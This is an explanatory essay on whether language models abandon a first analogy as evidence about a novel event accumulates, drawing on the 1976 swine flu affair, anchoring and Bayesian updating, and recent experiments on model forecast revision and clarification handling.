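# Do language models revise their first analogy as evidence about a novel event accumulates?

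## Judging a new event by comparing it with an old one

Analogical reasoning is the use of a familiar case to draw conclusions about an unfamiliar one. People rely on it most when an event has no close precedent, such as a new disease or a new kind of weapon. They choose the comparison early, when they have little other evidence, and later reports may show that it was a poor one. A good reasoner then replaces it with something better. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same task, because people ask them to forecast events, diagnose patients and explain incidents while the facts are still coming in. The question here is whether a model drops its first comparison, and whether it does so at the right time.

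### From an analogy to an expectation

Psychologists call the familiar case the source (or base) and the new one the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines the two as alike when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things related look alike. A standard example compares electric current to flowing water. Pressure corresponds to voltage, the pipe to the wire, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor. This set of correspondences is called the mapping. The reasoner can then use it to apply other facts about the source to the target. Narrowing a pipe reduces the flow, for example, so the reasoner can correctly infer that adding resistance reduces the current.

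The same mapping also suggests that a cut wire will leak electricity onto the floor. The analogy alone does not show that this inference is wrong, so a reasoner has to test it against what is already known about the target. For this reason, Gentner treats evaluation as a separate stage, after retrieving the source and mapping it. The inferences must be consistent with the mapping and with known facts about the target, and if the reasoner has a goal, they should be relevant to it.

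The weak point of this method is retrieving the old case. Two cases can share surface features, such as the setting or the sort of people or objects involved, or they can share structure, meaning the causal and other relations that drive the outcome. People more readily recall cases that share surface features. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner reports, Trench and Minervino gave people scenarios that paralleled scenes from popular films they had seen, including *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Surface likeness has some value, since things that look alike often work alike, and experts are better at retrieving cases by structure. Still, the first case to come to mind will often be the one that looks most like the new event, and it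 may not behave like it.

Researchers have argued over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, but Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems absent from the training data. Those models are now several generations old, and the argument was about finding an analogy in a puzzle, which is a different skill from abandoning one as evidence accumulates.

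A single past event can suggest what might happen next, but estimating a probability requires a set of past cases and a count of how they turned out. This set is called the comparison class, or reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from the frequency of breast cancer among women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used other categories and arrived at a different number without anyone making an arithmetic error. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples, and for a novel event it may contain hardly any.

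### Fort Dix and 1918

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through the barracks at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the laboratory of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency in Atlanta, reported that four of the men, including the one who died, had caught swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. The health secretary who inherited the resulting programme had requested the study.

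The Fort Dix virus brought to mind the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. There were grounds for the comparison. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused that pandemic and continued to infect people for about a decade before it was confined to pigs, so nobody under fifty was likely to have antibodies. The surface proteins of the Fort Dix virus also differed from those of the flu then circulating. Specialists call such a change an antigenic shift, and the shifts of 1957 and 1968 had each led to a pandemic.

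Because the two viruses were related, the analogy supported the inference that most of the population lacked immunity, but it gave no evidence of how deadly the new virus was. Still, anyone who thought of 1918 also thought of the deaths, even though no laboratory could test for virulence and nobody at CDC knew of a reason to expect another deadly virus.

Fort Dix could also be compared with the occasional transfers of a pig virus to a few people, which go no further, or with the same type of virus in the 1920s, when it was mild. A third option was to compare it with earlier new strains. The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones did this at a meeting of CDC's advisers on March 10, and said that a pandemic had followed whenever a new strain had appeared. This comparison gave the most alarming forecast, but it rested on only three cases, 1918, 1957 and 1968, because no others had left a usable record.

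By the time of that meeting, investigators had found one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits with signs of infection, all in the same camp, and no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. They gave those figures to Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards but did not argue for them at the meeting. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006), who directed the federal institute for infectious disease research at the time, instead recalls a near consensus in February that a pandemic was imminent. Both accounts depend on memory, and hindsight may have lowered the advisers' estimates, though they were interviewed within about two years and Krause wrote thirty years later.

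It is clearer that officials stated the comparison more strongly as it moved up the government. CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a March 13 memorandum of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and listed the 1918 death toll among the facts. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus was coming back and was projected to kill one million Americans, twice the 1918 toll in a population that had doubled. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

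By late June swine flu had not appeared even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had backed the programme in March, now argued for holding the vaccine in reserve and training volunteers to give it quickly if the virus returned. Sencer answered that if a campaign began after an outbreak, flu would spread faster than people could be vaccinated. State officials added that their plans were too far along to change. A clear majority of the advisers reaffirmed mass vaccination.

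The swine flu vaccination programme began on October 1, 1976, and reached more than 40 million civilians. Only one case of swine flu that autumn could not be traced directly to pigs. The government suspended the programme on December 16 because no pandemic was in sight and reports had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness. Early data put the risk at eleven times the normal rate, though that was still only about 1 in 105,000. Much later, a group at Johns Hopkins estimated that each person infected with the 1976 virus would have passed it on to 1.1 or 1.2 others. Krause notes that this rate suggests the virus would not have caused a major epidemic.

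At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, an adviser and public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point, as the disease and the preparations progressed, the government would stop getting ready to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter in the room, nobody answered. *Reflections*, the concluding chapter of the 1978 report, puts the question more generally: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later named it "Alexander's question" and urged policymakers to ask it routinely, because a serious answer exposes the causal links that people believe past experience has established. In 1976, a serious answer would have shown how much of the case for vaccinating everybody rested on the comparison with 1918.

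The only condition Ford had publicly named for the programme was that a pandemic might come. Without an answer, he had no grounds to reconsider as long as his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible, with a probability they called unknown. *Reflections* adds that anyone in his position would have been stuck.

But one participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that by June an explosive outbreak already seemed "more and more remote". The plan stayed the same even as estimates changed, partly because the doctors involved thought that failing to vaccinate before a pandemic would be far worse than vaccinating for one that never came. Clinging to a belief is therefore too simple an explanation for the affair. The comparison, probability and recommended action in a language model's answers can also change independently, so a test that records only one of them can mislead researchers about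 the others.

### Anchoring on a number and on an analogy

Anchoring occurs when an initial value or idea influences later judgements more than its worth as evidence justifies. The classic demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

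A second experiment in the article more closely resembles the problem of a first analogy, because the participants produced the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little, so those who began with small numbers ended lower.

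Anchoring on an analogy (analogical anchoring) is harder to identify. The number on a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the United Nations, so any influence it has is a mistake. But the 1918 pandemic did have some bearing on Fort Dix, and a reasoner should have given it some weight. Only the excess counts as anchoring, so identifying it requires working out how much weight was right.

Revising an analogy also differs from revising a numerical estimate. A reasoner can gradually adjust an estimate from 25 to 30, and can gradually adjust their confidence in an analogy, but to abandon the analogy they usually need another case to replace it, and may not have one. Meanwhile, the analogy affects how they interpret new reports. In March 1976 some specialists worried that the virus was spreading unnoticed and "seeding itself" for an eruption the following season. On that reading, weeks without a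 case were not reassuring.

Anchoring on a number and anchoring on an analogy can also reinforce each other. For example, Mathews's figure of one million deaths came directly from an analogy.

### What a language model has in front of it

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text it has so far, selects one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. The text available to it at any moment is its context, which normally includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. Training sets the model's internal parameters, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Some products also keep notes between conversations, but these too affect an answer by being added to the context.

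Suppose a user describes the first Fort Dix cases and the model replies that they resemble those of the 1918 flu pandemic. When the user sends a second report, the model's next answer depends on the whole conversation, including that reply. But the reply adds no evidence about the outbreak, because the model produced it from the first report and its training, both of which are still available. If the reply's presence alone pulls the next answer further towards the 1918 comparison than the two reports warrant, the model has anchored on its earlier answer.

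This can happen within a single answer, because many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a comparison made at the start of that reasoning becomes context for the rest. When a long conversation outgrows the space available, some systems replace the older part with a summary, which could easily keep the comparison but drop the details that count against it.

A model can process its earlier reply and still contradict it in the next sentence, so none of this shows that models do anchor. Only experiments can determine how much the earlier reply affects later ones.

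### What there is to measure

A researcher could give a model the Fort Dix reports one at a time, with names and dates disguised so that it cannot simply recall the outcome, and ask after each report which past event the outbreak most resembles. The researcher would record the model's first comparison, whether it changes, after which report, and to what. The new comparison matters because it shows which predictions have changed. A model that switches from 1918 to the milder pandemic of 1957 has changed its prediction of how many people will die but hardly changed its prediction of how far the virus will spread, while one that switches to a limited transfer from pigs has changed both.

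A model can abandon its first analogy too early or too late. One negative test from a neighbouring town is weak evidence, so a model that drops the comparison with 1918 because of it has moved too early. A model that is still forecasting a second 1918 the following spring has waited too long. Abandonment is timely when it happens at the point where the accumulated evidence favours another comparison class. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to find that point.

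Most of the relevant experiments track forecasts, diagnoses, hypotheses or numbers as evidence arrives. They do not track a named analogy, so we can only infer from them how models revise analogies. Their results also conflict: some suggest that models stick to their first interpretation, some that they overreact to the latest evidence, and some that they revise well unless something makes them answer early.

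## When the evidence should end a comparison

To judge whether a model drops a comparison too early or too late, a researcher needs to know what the evidence justified at each stage. Bayes' rule supplies that standard. The reasoner starts with a probability for each comparison class (the prior) and works out how probable a new report would be if the event belonged to that class (the likelihood). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one, gives the revised probabilities (the posteriors):

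P(class | report) = P(class) × P(report | class) ÷ P(report)

The posteriors then serve as the priors for the next report.

A reasoner can make a forecast without settling on one comparison class. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) write the forecast as an average of the hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by that hypothesis's current probability. The same formula works with comparison classes in place of hypotheses.

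### An invented outbreak

Suppose that doctors in a port city report a cluster of severe pneumonia. The first cases look like influenza, so a reasoner gives a probability of 0.70 to the outbreak behaving like influenza, 0.20 to it behaving like SARS (the coronavirus disease that health authorities contained in 2003), and 0.10 to neither. Three reports follow:

1. Patients seem to infect others only once they are seriously ill, as with SARS.
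2. Cases appear across the city in people with no known contact with a patient, which is common with influenza and was rare with SARS.
3. People fall ill about two weeks after exposure, which is far too slow for influenza and slow even for SARS.

For the first report, the likelihoods are 0.1 under influenza, 0.6 under SARS and 0.4 under neither. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.23, so the posterior for influenza is 0.07 ÷ 0.23, or 0.30. The last column of the table gives the forecast chance that more than a million people catch the disease within a year. It assumes this chance is 0.9 if the outbreak is like influenza, 0.1 if it is like SARS and 0.4 if it is like neither.

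| Stage | Likelihoods (influenza, SARS, neither) | Like influenza | Like SARS | Like neither | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Report one | 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Report two | 0.6, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Report three | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The influenza comparison falls behind, recovers, and then ends up less probable than "neither". A reasoner who permanently ruled out influenza after the first report would have given "neither" a probability of 0.77 after the second and forecast a 0.33 chance of a million infections, about half the correct figure.

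After the second report, the forecast is almost the same as it was at the start, but the probability of "neither" has nearly tripled, a change that can't be seen from the forecast alone.

The calculation assumes that the reports are independent within each class. If two reports described the same patients, counting both in full would move the probabilities too far.

### How far to move, and when to let go

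The weight of evidence is how much a report changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses. Researchers often give it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a report that is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other has a weight of 10 decibans. Weights can be added together, which makes it easy to see what each report contributed.

Influenza starts 8.5 decibans ahead of "neither". The first report lowers that lead by 6.0, the second raises it by 0.8 and the third lowers it by 9.0, leaving influenza 5.8 behind. Influenza's apparent recovery after the second report comes mostly from the evidence against SARS, on which influenza gains 10.8 decibans.

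Underreaction means updating by less than the evidence justifies, and overreaction means updating by more. A reasoner who gave every report half its proper weight would move the probability of influenza from 0.70 to 0.50, 0.68 and then 0.47, and would still rank influenza first. A reasoner who gave every report double its proper weight would move it to 0.07, 0.38 and then 0.01. This second reasoner would favour "neither" one report too soon and give it a final probability of 0.98, when the evidence supports 0.71. If the outbreak did turn out to be something new, that reasoner would seem to have judged it well, so a single outcome is a poor guide to whether someone overreacted.

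Bayes' rule also implies that reasoners should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, because they should already have accounted for any change they expect. The Martingale score, which researchers have applied to language models, uses this to detect entrenchment, in which updates predictably favour what the reasoner already believed.

A class's probability reaches zero only if a report is impossible under that class, and few reports are. Replacing the main comparison is therefore different from ruling it out. Timely abandonment requires only replacing it, and the old class should stay in the forecast with whatever probability it has left. In the outbreak, SARS was the better comparison after the first report, but only provisionally, and influenza should have returned after the second. Whether to stop preparing for influenza is a separate decision that depends on the consequences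 of each choice. A health department might reasonably keep some vaccine in production when the probability of influenza is 0.19.

Sometimes a reasoner can keep a comparison by adding an assumption that explains the misfit. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. As Gershman (2019) recounts, astronomers found Neptune through a telescope a year later, and the theory survived. The assumption was useful because astronomers could use it to work out where to look. The idea in 1976 that swine flu was "seeding itself" for the next season offered no similar test. If quiet weeks are equally likely with or without a coming pandemic, they have a weight of zero, and no number of them can count against the comparison with 1918. Writing down the likelihoods before the reports arrive exposes this problem early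 and is one way to answer Alexander's question about which evidence would change the plan.

### When the right class is missing

The outbreak calculation was easy partly because "like neither" was on the list. Without it, influenza would have started at 0.78, and the same three reports would have lowered it only to 0.64. Even with Bayes' rule applied correctly, influenza would have remained the most probable class, because the only alternative predicted the reports almost as poorly. A class that is not on the list has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood.

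Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and 20 per cent in one that does not. All five tests are positive. If she began with equal priors, she should now think the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing five positives. This leads her to consider that the test strips might have been contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. Given the same prior as the others, this explanation is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, even though she has run no new tests.

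The warning sign was a result improbable under every hypothesis she had. Under Bayes' rule with a fixed list of hypotheses, this sign has no effect, because only the ratios between likelihoods affect the posteriors. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, show that the absolute values can matter to a rational reasoner who doubts the source. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unusual that the recipient may suspect a scam. In an outbreak, a report that fits none of the classes could likewise mean that the report is wrong or that the list is too short.

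The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, which the philosopher Abner Shimony introduced in 1970 to cover all hypotheses nobody has yet proposed. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, its probability is subtracted from the catch-all, which John Earman called "shaving off". Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged. If someone proposed a fourth class for the outbreak, influenza would remain 1.75 times as probable as SARS, however probable the new class was.

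The catch-all's probability is harder to set. Shimony thought it should have no number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, since nobody can work out how well an unstated theory fits the evidence. They recommend calculating as if the truth were on the current list. When a new hypothesis appears, the reasoner gives it a prior and recalculates. This avoids the problem that worried Earman, in which each new theory would start with a smaller share of the probability than the last. They accept that every probability then becomes conditional on the list, so the reasoner can say which listed class is best supported, but not how probable it is that any of them is right.

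De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people often know enough about a catch-all to give it a probability. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature can reasonably think it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without a third genre in mind. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can expect the current ones to fail too. Many ordinary hypotheses are also no easier to assess. For example, a person with no training in physics has little idea how to weigh supersymmetry against quantum gravity.

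This seems right about the prior, since a reasoner could look up how often the first comparison failed in past outbreaks and use that rate for "neither". But the reasoner still wouldn't know what to expect if "neither" were true. In the outbreak example, the 0.4 chance of a million infections under that class was an assumption. If the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1, the final forecast could be anything from 0.18 to 0.89. The evidence can therefore be strong enough to reject the first analogy but leave the reasoner with almost no forecast until somebody thinks of a more specific class.

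Philosophers also disagree about preserving the old ratios. De Canson lists Richard Bradley among the defenders of the rule and Anna Mahtani and Richard Pettigrew among those who reject it. An example that causes trouble for the rule is the new possibility that a laboratory's influenza test gives false positives. This removes much of the reason for suspecting influenza without affecting the reason for suspecting SARS.

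A more practical danger is that people invent new hypotheses after seeing the evidence and can tailor them to fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide give an example with ten observations from a process that produces one outcome 90 per cent of the time. A hypothesis tailored to "predict" the whole sequence with certainty needs a prior only slightly above 1 in 200 to reach a posterior above 1 in 10. They prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can prevent a reasoner from converging on the truth, even when the true hypothesis is already on the list. If the supply eventually stops, it no longer prevents convergence.

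Their solution is to stop old evidence from counting for or against a new hypothesis. They treat it as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the reasoner did, limit its prior, and let later evidence raise or lower its probability. This would prevent the food inspector from concluding straight away that her strips were contaminated. That seems too strict, since the explanation was simple and not tailored to her results, but she could easily test a strip on something she knew to be clean. The same precaution suits analogies. A new comparison that accounts for all the reports so far deserves serious attention, but its prediction about the next report is a fairer test of it.

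### How people compare with the standard

In a standard experiment of the 1960s, researchers drew coloured poker chips from one of two bags with known contents and asked participants how probable it was that the chips came from each bag. Participants usually revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism did not depend on the priors and was weaker when each piece of data was less informative. Estimates therefore fell furthest short when the evidence was strong, the kind that ought to end a comparison. Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, extended the work to four rival hypotheses about a simulated radar system, and participants gave a new estimate after each dot on the display.

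The reason for conservatism is less clear. Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights* that people could be giving too much weight to the prior or too little to the evidence, and that the pattern alone does not show which. Noor and Yang's model adds the possibility that people do not fully trust what the experimenter told them, in which case a smaller update could be rational.

The order of the evidence also affects people's judgements. Under Bayes' rule, order doesn't change the final answer, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The three outbreak reports would lead to 0.19, 0.11 and 0.71 however they arrived. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 model of belief adjustment predicts that order does matter. Its central assumption, as described in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), is that the stronger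 a belief is, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. Suppose that bad news removes 40 per cent of a belief and good news closes 40 per cent of the gap to certainty. Starting from 0.50, bad news followed by good news leads to 0.58, while the reverse order leads to 0.42. The later item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the effect for conflicting evidence, and it persisted even after participants were trained.

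People can also give too much weight to early evidence, especially when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment by Thaker and colleagues in which people saw examples from an unknown category of numbers. One group saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39. They tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that category even as they saw more multiples of three. Another group saw the same numbers with 31 near the end, settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31, which does not fit. Anchoring was stronger when participants also had to memorise other numbers. The computer model reproduced this when it could hold fewer hypotheses at once, so the first category may persist partly because people have few alternatives in mind. Of these experiments,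 this one is closest to a first analogy because people anchored on a category rather than a quantity.

Evidence from real forecasting is more encouraging. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the least accurate made large, infrequent ones. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy. Accuracy here means the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

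The better scores of forecasters who made small updates are not a reason to shrink updates, because these forecasters were mostly better from the start and had less to correct. Those who updated often gained their advantage over time. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update up to 30 per cent smaller, the final scores became as much as 4 per cent worse. Making updates 20 to 30 per cent larger improved the scores by only 0.3 per cent, which suggests slight underreaction. By a different measure in the same study, however, forecasts moved around too much on average, so it remains unclear, even with this large data set, whether people generally move too little or too far.

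An hour of training, which included how to build comparison classes and calculate how often each kind of event occurs, improved forecasters' accuracy by about 8 to 10 per cent over a season. Trained forecasters' updates were also 12 per cent smaller on average. Forecasters who start with a well-chosen comparison class probably have less to revise later.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials. Large shifts also occur in the invented outbreak, where three reports change the correct probability of influenza by 40, 31 and 43 percentage points. The average update in the tournament was 20 points. A forecaster who made only small updates during the outbreak would be underreacting.

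## The case that models hold on to their first reading

In the invented outbreak, a reasoner who gave every report half its proper weight would still have ranked influenza first at the end. Several researchers think language models make this kind of mistake. In their view, once a model has settled on a reading, it adds later information to that reading as a detail, even when the information shows that the reading was wrong. If they are right, a model that compared a new outbreak with the 1918 pandemic would keep forecasting a similar pandemic, adjusting the numbers slightly with each report.

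The evidence for this view comes from forecasts, ambiguous requests, factual questions and logic puzzles, not from analogies.

The first tests used logic puzzles. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) adapted a psychology experiment from 1989. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises. One is that she will study late if the library stays open, which makes the conclusion uncertain because the library might close. The other is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This adds another possible reason for her to be there, so the conclusion stands. About 30 models, all now several generations old, were generally poor at this task. Those that did better when the conclusion should change often did worse when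 it should stay the same.

Small models still revise too little in some cases and too much in others. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes minimal edits to the premises of logic problems, found that some kept conclusions that the edit had overturned, some became uncertain, and some occasionally reversed an answer that should have stood. A fair test of the view therefore has to include cases where the answer should stay the same, because otherwise a model that changed its answer every time would get full marks.

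### Forecasts that move too little

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts of the same event. For each comment on a question, they searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

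Each model made one forecast from the question alone, as if on the day it was posted, and another with the news article, as if on the day it appeared. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the crowd's forecast. They did not use the eventual outcome, which is a poor guide to whether an update was justified.

They concluded that models often adjust their forecasts in the right direction but by too little. The table gives the results for probabilities the models stated on a scale from 1 to 10. The "R1" models are versions trained to reason before answering. A positive number in the last column means the forecast was further from the crowd's after the news than before.

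| Model | Same direction as crowd, one news item | Same direction, all news so far | Mean squared gap between model's and crowd's change | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 25% | 26% | 0.0258 | +0.0232 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | – | 0.0262 | +0.0238 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 35% | 32% | 0.0232 | +0.0210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | – | 0.0256 | +0.0231 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 34% | 30% | 0.0237 | +0.0214 |
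| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | – | 0.0267 | +0.0244 |

These figures support the conclusion only weakly. A forecast could go up, go down or stay the same, so random guessing would match the crowd about a third of the time. No model did much better than that. The models improved when Yuan and colleagues asked them directly whether the news should raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model then agreed with the crowd 47 per cent of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter one 49 per cent.

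There is even less evidence on the size of updates. A squared gap is the same whether a model moved too little or too far. The clearest sign that models move too little is that the two larger R1 models, when asked directly, strongly favoured "still", while the smallest often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not at all. Researchers using the Martingale score have also reported entrenchment, but that is a different fault from updating too little.

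Some of the sluggishness may come from the scale. A model that answers from 1 to 10 cannot show a move from 60 to 63 per cent, yet the scoring counted even a tiny move by the crowd. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities calculated from the models' tokens gave similar agreement, between 21 and 34 per cent. This second measure is also useful because Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence a model states is a poor guide to how likely its answer is to be right.

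A small update is also not always an error. The crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question was posted, while the model was given only the title and headline of a single article. If the article was minor, or reported something forecasters already expected, the model was right to update less than the crowd. Yuan and colleagues partly tested this by giving the R1 models every news item up to that point. The two larger models then agreed with the crowd less often, and more often updated when the crowd had not changed its forecast. Their typical mistake became updating unnecessarily rather than holding on to an earlier forecast.

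The second forecast also came from a fresh prompt that did not include the first, so seeing an earlier answer cannot have kept the forecasts from moving. The models may have had strong expectations from training or made poor use of the headline. All six were open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. EvolveCast is therefore weak evidence about the systems people would now use to follow an outbreak.

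### Requests that the model misread

Suppose a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model interprets the review as a board meeting and makes the memo upbeat and strategic. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were for the board.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Clarification Is Not Correction* to introduce what they call early posterior collapse, in which a model behaves as if it had already ruled out every reading but one. Their 290 main tasks covered writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request, and a later message settled which reading was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers for success and for "contamination", meaning traces of the abandoned reading. These tasks are closer to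 revising an analogy than EvolveCast's are, because the model has to replace an interpretation rather than just adjust a number.

Both models succeeded more often when the clarified request came before the ambiguous one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0 per cent of cases with the clarified request first and 42.8 per cent with the ambiguous one first. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 per cent. In a third version with the full request, Pro succeeded in 54.2 per cent of cases and Flash in 62.3 per cent, so message order accounted for only part of the loss.

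A recency effect like the one psychologists found in people would, in its simplest form, predict the opposite result, because the models did worse when the clarification came last. But a model could also concentrate on a short clarification and neglect the longer request before it, and Lin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled recency out. Neglect seems unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which met the explicit constraints in the request equally often in both orders (74.2 and 74.1 per cent). Flash met them less often when the ambiguous request came first (71.8 per cent, against 75.7), so neglect may explain some of its losses. Contamination also did not consistently rise in that order, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to the old reading.

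The differences between types of task are more suggestive. The first two columns of figures below come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The other two come from a separate test of whether a model that acknowledges a correction also acts on it.

| Task | Success | Contamination score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
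| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

A writer can fix a wrong assumption about the audience by rewriting some sentences, but an early assumption about the form of a program's data can affect every function that uses that data. This would explain why coding answers kept the most traces and why models acknowledged corrections to code more often than they acted on them. Alternatively, coding may have been the hardest task, but that would explain the low success rate more easily than the traces. Lin and colleagues warn that traces in the structure of a program are especially hard to measure, and they relied on an automatic grader.

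In ordinary conversations, the models revised their answers 90.7 per cent of the time. The average contamination score was 0.177, and only 1.2 per cent of answers scored 2 or more. So the usual fault was incomplete revision. If this carries over to analogies, a model might correctly drop its comparison of an outbreak to the 1918 flu pandemic but keep a death toll or vaccination plan based on it.

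### The pull of the model's own answer

A long conversation could affect a model in many ways besides showing it what it said earlier. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the earlier answer by erasing it.

Researchers asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" as it answered, adjusted using 40,000 other questions to match how often the model was right. Because they never asked the model how confident it was, the conversation contained no statement of confidence that it could read later. Before the second question, the researchers either left the first answer in the transcript or replaced it with "xx". Replacing the answer removed the model's only record of it, while the researchers still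 knew what the model had chosen and how confident it had been. Researchers can't do this with human participants, who remember what they chose.

The second message described advice from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. It did not really exist, but its stated accuracy made it possible to calculate the right response with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

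(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5 per cent when it could not. Some of this difference is harmless, because a model that answers the same question twice will sometimes choose differently by chance, and seeing the first choice prevents that. Seeing the first choice also made Gemma overconfident, which is harder to justify. When it received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden but 0.21 too high with the answer visible, although it had learned nothing new.

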